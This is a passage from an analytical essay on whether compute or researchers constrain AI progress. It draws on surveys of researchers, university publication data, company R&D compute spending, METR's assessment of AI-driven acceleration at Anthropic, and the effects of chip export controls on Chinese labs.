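This is a good argument against a σ of zero, because if σ were zero, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is a weaker argument against a value like 0.7, because the number of researchers grew greatly over the same years and could have made up for part of the loss. It also assumes that we would have noticed a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models have only an average rate of algorithmic progress, which analysts assume was constant because they have nothing better. A worldwide count also doesn't show how many experiments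 a leading company could run, and those companies were acquiring chips very quickly.

Eth and Davidson think AI research could accelerate without new hardware, but they still expect that fixed hardware would cut the returns to research by about half. Each time hardware improved, researchers could look for methods that work at a scale nobody had tried, and they may have found the easiest improvements at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would run out of easy improvements sooner. To allow for this and other effects of fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

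### Randomised budgets and a question for managers

Whitfill and Wu also helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which in September 2026 called their earlier findings inconclusive, both because the data are poor and because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. The two models disagree on this second point. More years of the same kind of data would not settle it as long as companies keep secret how much compute they use for research.

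AI companies have also begun to use chips to do some of the researchers' work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Wu had reasonably assumed that AI contributed no labour before 2025. A company that buys chips now may use them to run more experiments, to supply AI labour, or both, so the newer paper treats these two uses of compute as separate inputs. It found no data on how much companies spend on AI labour.

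The paper's preferred solution is an experiment in which an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute. Managers normally give the most chips to the teams they expect to succeed, so in a simple comparison, the effect of a team's talent would look like an effect of its chips. Ho and Whitfill had already proposed random compute budgets in 2025. Such a trial would be expensive, though replacing some of the human staff with AI agents would reduce the cost. It would also have to run for a long time to capture large discoveries. If two ideas account for most of the progress since 2012, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates, a trial of a few months would mostly measure small improvements.

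The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. If extra researchers are useless without extra compute, and vice versa, the answers should be close to zero in the first two cases and up to 100 per cent in the third. An answer well below 100 per cent in the third case would suggest that adding researchers leads to duplicated work.

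However, asking managers about a doubling of compute is a poor way to tell the less extreme cases apart. With equal weights, doubling compute should produce 33 per cent more progress if σ is 0.5 and 46 per cent more if σ is 2, a difference that hardly anyone could judge. For ten times the compute, the figures are about 80 per cent and 330 per cent, and a manager whose company's compute has grown that much in the past few years might be able to say which is closer.

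## Students, universities and what researchers say limits them

AI companies can choose how to split their budgets between chips and staff, but most students and university researchers have to use whatever machines they can get. People who want to give them cheap, powerful computers hope that more of them will take part in AI research and that the field will move faster as a result. It is much easier to test whether more of them take part than whether this speeds up the field.

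After 2012, AI experiments came to need more hardware, and more specialised hardware, while hardware needs in other parts of computer science changed much less. If cheap machines let more people take part in research, the growing need for expensive ones should have shut some people out of AI.

### Who gained and lost ground after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked for this effect in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They used AlexNet's win in 2012 as the dividing line because hardly anyone had expected neural networks trained on graphics chips to do so well.

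They used the non-AI conferences to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without that surprise. In essence, they combined the records of the non-AI conferences in the proportions that best matched each AI conference before 2012, then tracked that combination in later years. The table shows how far the actual AI conferences differed from this estimate, in papers per conference per year. The middle column counts a joint paper in full for every group involved, and the last column divides the credit among the authors.

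| Group | Change, counting papers in full | Change, dividing the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Six papers is a large loss for universities ranked 301 to 500, which together averaged only 22 papers per conference. Universities ranked 51 to 200 seem to have lost ground only when credit for joint papers is divided, which suggests that they kept up their paper counts by joining larger teams.

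Much of the top universities' gain came from papers written with companies. These rose by 26 per conference, about two thirds of the universities' total increase, while universities ranked 301 to 500 added only four such papers per conference. Some students at leading universities may therefore have had access to a company's machines without their university buying any.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the change partly to a "compute divide", and the timing is consistent with this. Until 2014, few researchers trained networks on GPUs, and the large firms' lead was small. It grew quickly from 2016, when new chips made it practical to train on many processors at once, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed found no such rise when they applied the same method to software engineering conferences.

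However, that check shows only that something happened in AI, where firms had advantages besides chips. They hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, bought dozens of start-ups mainly for their staff, and owned large private datasets. Lower-ranked universities may have fallen behind because they lacked people or data as well as chips, and the paper counts cannot separate these three causes.

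Some evidence from other fields suggests that cheap access to computing narrows the gap between researchers. Ahmed and Wahed cite a study of Bitnet, an early computer network, which helped researchers at middle-ranking universities more than those at elite ones. Another study found that information technology helped scientists at less prestigious universities, and women, more than others. A cheap general tool seems to give the most help to people who had the least before, as advocates of machines for students would expect.

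### Taking part and moving the field forward

None of this shows that AI progressed more slowly after 2012. Ahmed and Wahed adjusted for the total number of papers at each conference, so their figures describe who wrote the papers and leave out the growth of the field. Methods kept improving over those years, but nobody knows what the researchers whose share of papers fell would otherwise have contributed.

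Paper counts are also a poor guide to influence. In *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth among companies by number of publications, but their work received far fewer citations per author than Google's or Microsoft's.

Cottier and colleagues traced the methods used in the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 to the papers that introduced them. Google, OpenAI and Meta introduced most of these methods. Google's methods appeared most often, about three times as often as OpenAI's. If a few companies supply most of the methods in the largest models, a wider spread of authors at conferences might change the speed of progress very little.

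The study warrants caution because it compared companies with one another, not with universities, and looked only at very large language models. Such models are more likely to include ideas already shown to work at that scale, so a good idea from a small laboratory could be missing from them because nobody with enough chips had tried it.

Many universities could have bought the eight chips used for the transformer, so Google's advantage in that case probably came more from the people it employed and what they already knew than from its hardware. Google's lead therefore doesn't show that its ideas came from having more computing power.

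Academics were still arguing about this in June 2026, when Mengdi Wang said that research had become impossible without compute and Pasquale Minervini pointed to award-winning work done overnight on one chip. Minervini's example shows that such research is possible, but not how many researchers could do it, because prizes draw attention to projects that succeeded rather than those that people gave up or never started. Only some questions can be studied on one chip, so whether researchers say compute limits them will depend a good deal on what they want to study.

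The trend supports Wang's view. Barnett estimates that the cost of the experiments behind a typical new idea has roughly doubled every year, even though computing has become cheaper. A student with a fixed budget can therefore buy more computing each year and still fall further behind what those experiments require. Cheap machines would help most in research where small tests remain informative.

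### What American researchers told CSET

Before a government spends heavily on chips for universities, it would help to know whether researchers there lack them. American proposals for a National AI Research Resource, a shared public facility, came to $2.25 billion. In June and July 2022, CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what held them back. CSET's report, *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and a later conference paper by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization* (2024), agree, but both draw on CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, so neither independently confirms the other.

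CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses to its survey. About two thirds of the people who finished it worked in universities and most of the rest in industry. CSET asked respondents to think of the project in which they had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for "large amounts of compute" and 51 per cent for "unique data".

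The question's wording favoured talent over compute. Every research project needs skill, but only some need a *large* amount of compute, and a project that depended completely on a modest amount would have scored low on compute. Asking "How important was access to enough compute?" might have produced a much smaller gap.

In another question, researchers had to choose what they would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled. Fifty-two per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Because they had to choose, their answers are better evidence that people were the tighter limit, at least for an ordinary project in 2022. Language models now do some of the programming that these researchers wanted to hire people for, so the answers might be different today.

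CSET also asked respondents how often a shortage had made them change their plans in the past two years. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 per cent had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason. A typical researcher could apparently keep going by making the experiment smaller. That compromise may do more harm than the researcher realises if small tests miss good ideas, as they did with some of the improvements that helped large language models most.

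Researchers can also avoid the shortage by choosing projects that suit their machines. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. That researcher would truthfully report no shortage of compute. The field loses something only if the avoided projects were better than the chosen ones, which the survey could not measure.

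The sample has a similar gap. CSET's contact list had about 31,000 people on it, and fewer than 2 per cent of them answered. Most people on the list had published in leading journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021. The list was much less likely to include people who had failed to publish there because they lacked a good machine, and cheap hardware is supposed to help those people.

### Universities compared with companies

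Academics in the survey reported spending less on compute than people in industry, but there was no clear difference in the GPU hours they had used on their largest projects. Gelles and colleagues consider GPU hours more reliable than reported spending, partly because 82 per cent of academics used machines owned by their institutions, which some may have counted as free. However, a new chip can do several times as much calculation in an hour as an old one. The survey did not record which chips people had, so equal hours could hide a large difference in compute.

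Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. Even so, they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions. Most did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for a company.

The people who already used the most compute were the most worried, especially in universities. People who like large experiments may choose fields that need them, and using a large machine may also teach people what they could do with a larger one, as Karpathy said GPT-3 had taught him. Either way, heavy users would probably be the first to apply for time on a public machine. CSET warns that such a programme could widen the gap it was supposed to close. Reserving part of the machine for newcomers might prevent this, though they would also need people to help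 them use it.

When CSET asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. They could choose more than one. Grants are popular because researchers can spend them on whatever they lack, but compute came second even in a survey where most people put talent first.

In the written comments, one researcher complained that "papers are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments". If so, researchers would need more compute to publish even when a small test was enough to show that an idea worked. But five people doubted that a government machine would stay up to date and well supported. Another wanted public money spent on people, because that investment would bring returns for 30 or 40 years, while hardware would last three to five.

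### What researchers think cheaper computing contributed

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked a broader question in three surveys. It asked researchers to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if one ingredient of AI research had been scarcer. The table gives the median answers from the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

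| Imagined change | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Computing became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

Each figure for 2016 is based on only 59 to 71 answers. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17 per cent of those invited, but each person saw only some of the questions. All had recently published at one of two major machine learning conferences.

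The rows describe cuts of different sizes. One halves the research effort, from 1,000 people to 500, while the hardware question leaves computing four times as expensive as it really was, which amounts to two halvings. If each halving did the same proportional damage, a total loss of 50 per cent would mean losing about 29 per cent each time, almost exactly what the 2016 respondents expected from halving the number of researchers. In 2022 the corresponding figures were 37 per cent for computing and 25 per cent for researchers, so respondents then expected a greater loss from halving computing. This calculation somewhat understates how important respondents thought hardware was, because the imagined shortage would have reached its full size only at the end of the period.

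Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in October 2023. The whole survey received 2,778 responses from authors at six leading conferences and journals, a response rate of 15 per cent among the people reached. Respondents again expected the largest loss from slower hardware progress. They expected the smallest losses from less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms, although algorithms had tied for first in 2016. The success of large language models may explain the change.

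Grace and colleagues are cautious about these answers because opinions about every ingredient varied widely and suspiciously many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some misread the question. They also note that the estimated losses were fairly similar across the five ingredients, which counts against the common belief that cheap computing has been the dominant cause of progress.

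The answers also combine two effects of hardware, since a loss of 60 per cent could come from smaller models, fewer new methods or both. The question about algorithms does not separate these effects, because algorithmic progress depends partly on the other ingredients. If cheap computing helps people find better algorithms, some of its contribution appears in both rows.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

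Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said that halving their numbers would do the least damage, while those surveyed by CSET said that talent mattered most. The answers differ partly because the two organizations asked about different things. A single project can fail without the right person, but a field with half as many researchers could drop its less promising projects and avoid some duplicated work. AI Impacts also told respondents to imagine researchers "of the same quality", so its question was not about losing the best ones.

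The surveys agree more about the past. CSET asked what had driven AI progress over the previous decade, and 59 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had, a larger share than for any other cause. For the next decade, only 40 per cent strongly agreed about compute, while the share for better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 per cent. A researcher could therefore believe that cheap hardware drove past progress and still prefer to spend additional money on hiring another researcher.

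But algorithms could matter more, as forecast, without hardware mattering less in finding them, and neither survey included a direct question about this. Gelles and colleagues mention an earlier survey with a closer question, in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least 50 per cent. If the speed-up were only 50 per cent, compute would be a very poor substitute for researchers, with an elasticity of substitution below 0.5 under the equal-weights formula. But "at least" allows for a much larger speed-up, so the survey doesn't establish how well compute can substitute for researchers.

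### Speed that researchers left unused

People's behaviour can show what they are short of even when their survey answers are unreliable. The 2018 online discussion that produced Alice and Bob began with the argument that researchers were not desperate for compute, because they did not use every known way of saving it.

The main evidence came from DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University started in October 2017 to find the fastest and cheapest ways to train neural networks. The first entry for ImageNet took ten days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, the fastest entry took 18 minutes and cost $35, making it about 800 times as fast as the first. The cheapest took 30 minutes and cost $14, about one-eightieth as much as the first.

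Part of the speedup came from hardware, since the fastest entry used 128 new chips and the first used eight old ones. But training time on one set of eight chips fell from 15 hours to three hours in four months. The contestants mostly used tricks that people already knew and that only had to be programmed, such as starting with small pictures and enlarging them during training. Even a team at Google, which was trying to show off the company's own chips, had to borrow ideas from fast.ai, a small group that held several of the best results.

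Another piece of evidence in the argument was how researchers chose settings such as the learning rate. Many tried every combination on a grid, although other methods needed less computing. One would expect researchers who are short of machine time to use those methods.

Critics answered that the fivefold gain on the eight chips was less impressive than it looked. The first entry had stored each number in 32 bits, and the chips ran much faster with 16. One critic thought switching to 16 bits should have produced a larger gain by itself. On this view, the engineers were mostly adapting old software to new hardware, which somebody has to do whenever the hardware changes. The original writer replied that training on one of Google's chips, which had used 16-bit numbers from the start, had still become about 4.5 times as fast. The critic suspected that much of that gain also came from tidying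 up code written for other machines.

A more important objection was that unused tricks don't show that researchers had no use for more compute. Researchers may leave a trick unused because buying more compute costs less than their time. The cheapest DAWNBench entry saved about $1,100 per training run. Someone who needed five runs would save $5,500, hardly enough to justify months of programming, while someone who needed 5,000 runs would save over $5 million. The unused tricks therefore show that compute was cheap compared with skilled labour for people doing small experiments.

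ImageNet was also a small task by 2018 standards. One critic estimated that it needed about a ten-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo, the Go program, and noted that AlphaGo's developers did use an efficient method to choose their settings. This fits CSET's later finding that heavy users of compute worried about it far more than everyone else.

Another participant described a problem from their own work that needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. They could have spent perhaps six months fitting it into a 32-gigabyte machine, but they spent a few thousand dollars on a larger machine instead. They thought that hardware limits also restrict the ideas people consider, an effect that would not show up in a count of unused tricks.

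DAWNBench's results are encouraging for students, though neither side emphasised this. By late 2018, someone who knew the right tricks could train a respectable ImageNet network for $14. A student with good software and the knowledge to use it could do as much as one with the old program and 80 times the budget. Free software that includes such tricks by default may therefore widen access as much as cheaper chips do, at least until the next generation of experiments needs more computing than either can make affordable.

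### A growing backlog outside AI

Faster testing helps only if researchers have ideas waiting to be tested. *AI in Science* (September 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, includes a survey of 637 researchers across the sciences in the United States and Britain. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Respondents reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week.

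Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, interviewed Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study. In the survey, 44 per cent of researchers said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of the work over the past two years. Physical experiments or data collection held up nearly a quarter, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

These scientists have become more like Bob, with more ideas than they can test. A faster computer would do little for a biologist whose experiment takes weeks in the lab. Codreanu expects quicker gains in fields where researchers can test a hypothesis entirely on a computer, though he says these fields still need compute, good data and reliable ways to measure success. Most AI research can be tested this way, so if AI researchers have a similar backlog of ideas, more hardware should help them more than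 it would help most scientists.

People also have to check the results. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 88 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time verifying its output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Faster hardware shortens this work only where a computer can do the checking.

A long backlog of hypotheses is not necessarily valuable. The study did not measure their quality, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. Most respondents thought AI was making their fields more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If the new hypotheses are mostly small variations on familiar ones, scientists could test all of them without finding the kind of idea that McCarthy thought AI lacked.

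## Inside the leading AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Leading AI companies spend most of their research and development (R&D) compute on work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, basic research, generating artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company knows how much went to each, but experiments alone account for less than 90 per cent of the total.

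### How the companies divide their compute

The OpenAI figure is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later described. The documents put the year's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Because OpenAI has not explained how it separates research from training, Epoch AI added the two together and estimated the cost of the final training runs from the models.

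Whitfill and Wu's much lower estimate, that experiments took a quarter of the total, seems to come from the same documents. If everything OpenAI called training went into finished models, experiments took $1 billion of the $4 billion total. Epoch AI's method avoids that assumption but requires a guess at the cost of the largest run, which produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, which is nearly a quarter of the $5 billion. A tenth is therefore a rough middle estimate of the share spent on final runs, though they remain a minority of the spending across the whole range.

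Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
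|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The shares are also based on spending, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because chips sit idle while people fix programs or decide what to run next. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

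Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the leaders to explore less, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

OpenAI's spending has since moved further towards exploration. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on all R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

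### What the spending says about managers' beliefs

If OpenAI's managers had thought that experiments mostly produce dead ends, they could have put the whole $5 billion into final runs about ten times as large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted a curve for transformers in which ten times the compute removes 19 per cent of the error that a better model could avoid. The managers gave up a gain of roughly that size, so they must have expected more from the experiments.

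The companies may have been wrong, since a company that fears falling behind can spend too much on research simply because its rivals do. Some of the trial runs show whether a very expensive final run is likely to fail, so they would be worth paying for even if nobody ever found a better method. A run ten times as large also needs ten times as many chips at once or ten times as long, which may not have been possible in 2024.

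Even if we know that a company spends 90% of its money on exploration, we can't infer what the next dollar would achieve, because the first thousand experiments might be indispensable and the next thousand nearly worthless.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Results are better evidence than budgets, and in 2026 Anthropic let an outside group, METR, examine its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing some fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free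 use of its models for the analysis.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In Anthropic's version, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other choices in the analysis, such as how to treat task difficulty, and it got 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

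The estimate also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

Readers cannot check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would bear directly on what compute contributes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* had listed the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies and the share of spending that goes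 to each research input among the biggest unknowns that new data could settle. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

### Was it AI, or something else?

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration it saw in October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

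In a comment on METR's findings, the writer known as nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced these models. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only about a year later. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup, it is odd that OpenAI had one of the same size before agents were much use.

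Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The second half depends on a few noisy scores, and METR saw internal data that might rule it out. On the public evidence alone, a single improvement in training explains Anthropic's record about as well as a general speedup in research does.

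METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic was merely running a known method on ever larger machines, but it does not settle whether the company had more compute for experiments.

### "Spam 10 ideas"

Staff remarks suggest that they did run many more trials. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now tried far more with AI's help. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of a later debate, quotes another saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

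These people sound like Bob with a very fast programmer working for him, which makes hardware more valuable to him. Suppose an idea takes two days to program and one day to run. A machine ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 3 days to 2.1, so he works 1.4 times as fast. If AI cuts the programming to a tenth of a day, the same upgrade shortens the cycle from 1.1 days to 0.2, and he works 5.5 times as fast. Researchers who had little use for faster chips can come to need them badly within a year, even if the chips and the quality of their ideas stay the same.

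The remarks don't include how many of the ten ideas worked, and ten quick experiments can produce nothing worth keeping. When ideas are very easy to try, people will try worse ones, and a smaller share should succeed. This would still be worthwhile if the number of successes rose, but the public version of METR's report doesn't include that number. Brinsa makes the same point about informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

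METR did not expect compute for experiments to become a serious bottleneck in the following twelve months. This could equally mean that researchers don't need many more chips or that Anthropic was about to get them.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

The economist Karthik Tadepalli took up this second possibility on 28 November. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips as well. The argument uses a Cobb-Douglas formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research:

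progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI makes the researchers twice as productive, progress becomes 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast with the same compute, and twice as fast if compute also doubles.

The formula also explains why a company would buy the additional compute. The usefulness of one more chip depends on the amount of labour per chip already in use, so doubling labour makes an additional chip 46 per cent more useful. If the price of chips stays the same, the company should keep adding them until labour per chip returns to its old level, which happens when compute has doubled.

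Because the two effects multiply, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to their exponents, with 55 per cent going to AI and 45 per cent to compute. Barlark reports that applying this split to METR's 80 per cent leaves AI with 44 percentage points and gives compute 36. The remaining 20 points still go to other causes.

This rests on two assumptions about how compute became available, one of which is that the price of additional chips does not rise. In practice, a company must buy them in a tight market or take them from final runs and paying customers, and each further chip is harder to spare. The table shows what the formula predicts when labour doubles and the company buys compute until more is no longer worth the price.

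| Price of one more chip after compute doubles | Compute the company uses | Speed of progress | AI's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 55% |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 72% |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 78% |
| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 81% |
| No more chips at any price | Unchanged | 1.46 times | 100% |

AI therefore gets 80 per cent of the shared credit only if the price rises about two and a half times with every doubling. But a rise half as steep is easy to imagine, and it would already return much of the credit to AI. The staff's complaints about compute suggest that compute and researchers are harder to substitute for each other than they are in the formula. If so, the company has more reason to expand both together, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would stay below 75 per cent even if the price quadrupled.

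The other assumption is that Anthropic could move compute to its researchers quickly. AI would earn 80 per cent of the shared credit only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible, because how to divide up compute is one of the main things such companies argue about. Large orders of chips take a long time to arrive, but a company can reassign its existing chips in a day.

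The exponents matter at least as much as the price. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's budget gives compute an exponent of 0.67, which would leave AI with only 26 of METR's 80 points. Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent of 0.2 would leave it with 64.

None of these figures measures what happened at Anthropic. Tadepalli infers that the company's experimental compute grew faster on the grounds that a sensible company would have let it, but nobody has published the actual amount. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so an acceleration would require it to have started growing faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and that Anthropic was also securing more. Expansion on this scale makes Tadepalli's inference reasonable, but a large part of the compute serves customers.

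METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, so a comparison with a world without AI can fairly credit AI with the whole gain of 100 per cent. With a fixed stock of chips, the gain would have been only 46 per cent. The second comparison is the one that matters for the value of hardware, and it implies that more than half of the company's speed-up depended on the extra chips.

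### A check on the arithmetic

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must be working if models are improving twice as fast as before. Models improve through both better methods and larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times.

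Researchers also need compute to test their methods. Cotra gave labour and experimental compute an exponent of one half each and assumed that experimental compute had not begun to grow faster, so labour must rise by the square of the improvement in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra assumed a two- to threefold improvement, which requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use them up more quickly, so Cotra's final guess was about ten times the labour.

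That agrees with the employees' own figure of 12, but the agreement is weak support because the employees voted with emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had thought it very unlikely that an earlier model let the staff do four hours' work in each hour.

Extra experimental compute would remove much of the need for such large increases in labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, improving methods three times as fast takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays on its earlier trend, but only three times the labour if compute keeps pace. Someone who doubts that AI has made researchers ten times as productive, but accepts that Anthropic's progress has doubled, has reason to suspect that compute contributed to the increase.

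### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but by nostalgebraist's reading of the index, its models have since improved faster than OpenAI's. More hardware evidently does not guarantee faster improvement. However, Anthropic could learn from what OpenAI had already shown to work, and a company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while by catching up.

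### Restricted chips in China

Answering the question requires a group of capable researchers who lost some of their hardware for reasons unrelated to their ideas. American export controls have come closest to creating one. Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia responded by selling them the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips, until stricter rules a year later stopped those sales too.

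DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours, just under two months on that cluster, and a cost of about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company saved compute in several ways. Its model has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion for each fragment of a word. Much of the calculation uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster but less exact. Engineers also reorganised the work so that chips could calculate while data was still travelling between them, which made up for some of the H800's weakness.

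People who think ideas matter more than hardware often cite this model, and it does show that a shortage can lead clever people to focus on saving compute. Hooker's argument about hardware applies here in reverse, since slow connections between chips made it worthwhile to work on a problem that richer laboratories could partly avoid by spending more.

However, the $5.6 million excludes all the earlier research and trial runs, as the report states. If DeepSeek divided its compute as the three companies in the table did, its R&D compute for the model would have cost about $25 million to $58 million, a very small sum for OpenAI but a large one for a university. DeepSeek used thousands of good chips to find its savings, so its record is evidence of what researchers can do with less hardware than the leaders have, but hardly any evidence of what they could do with none.

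The gap between Chinese and American models is also poor evidence about discovery, because a company that only copied the leader would stay the same distance behind, however little it discovered itself. Chinese companies read the same papers as American ones, and some have learned directly from American models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, more than its Chinese competitors DeepSeek or Moonshot did. This kind of training, called distillation, also lets a company benefit from the compute used to build the larger model.

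Chinese laboratories could also get around the chip restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so nobody can say how much compute they lost. Those that did lose some had less for experiments, final training runs and serving customers, which makes the three effects hard to separate.

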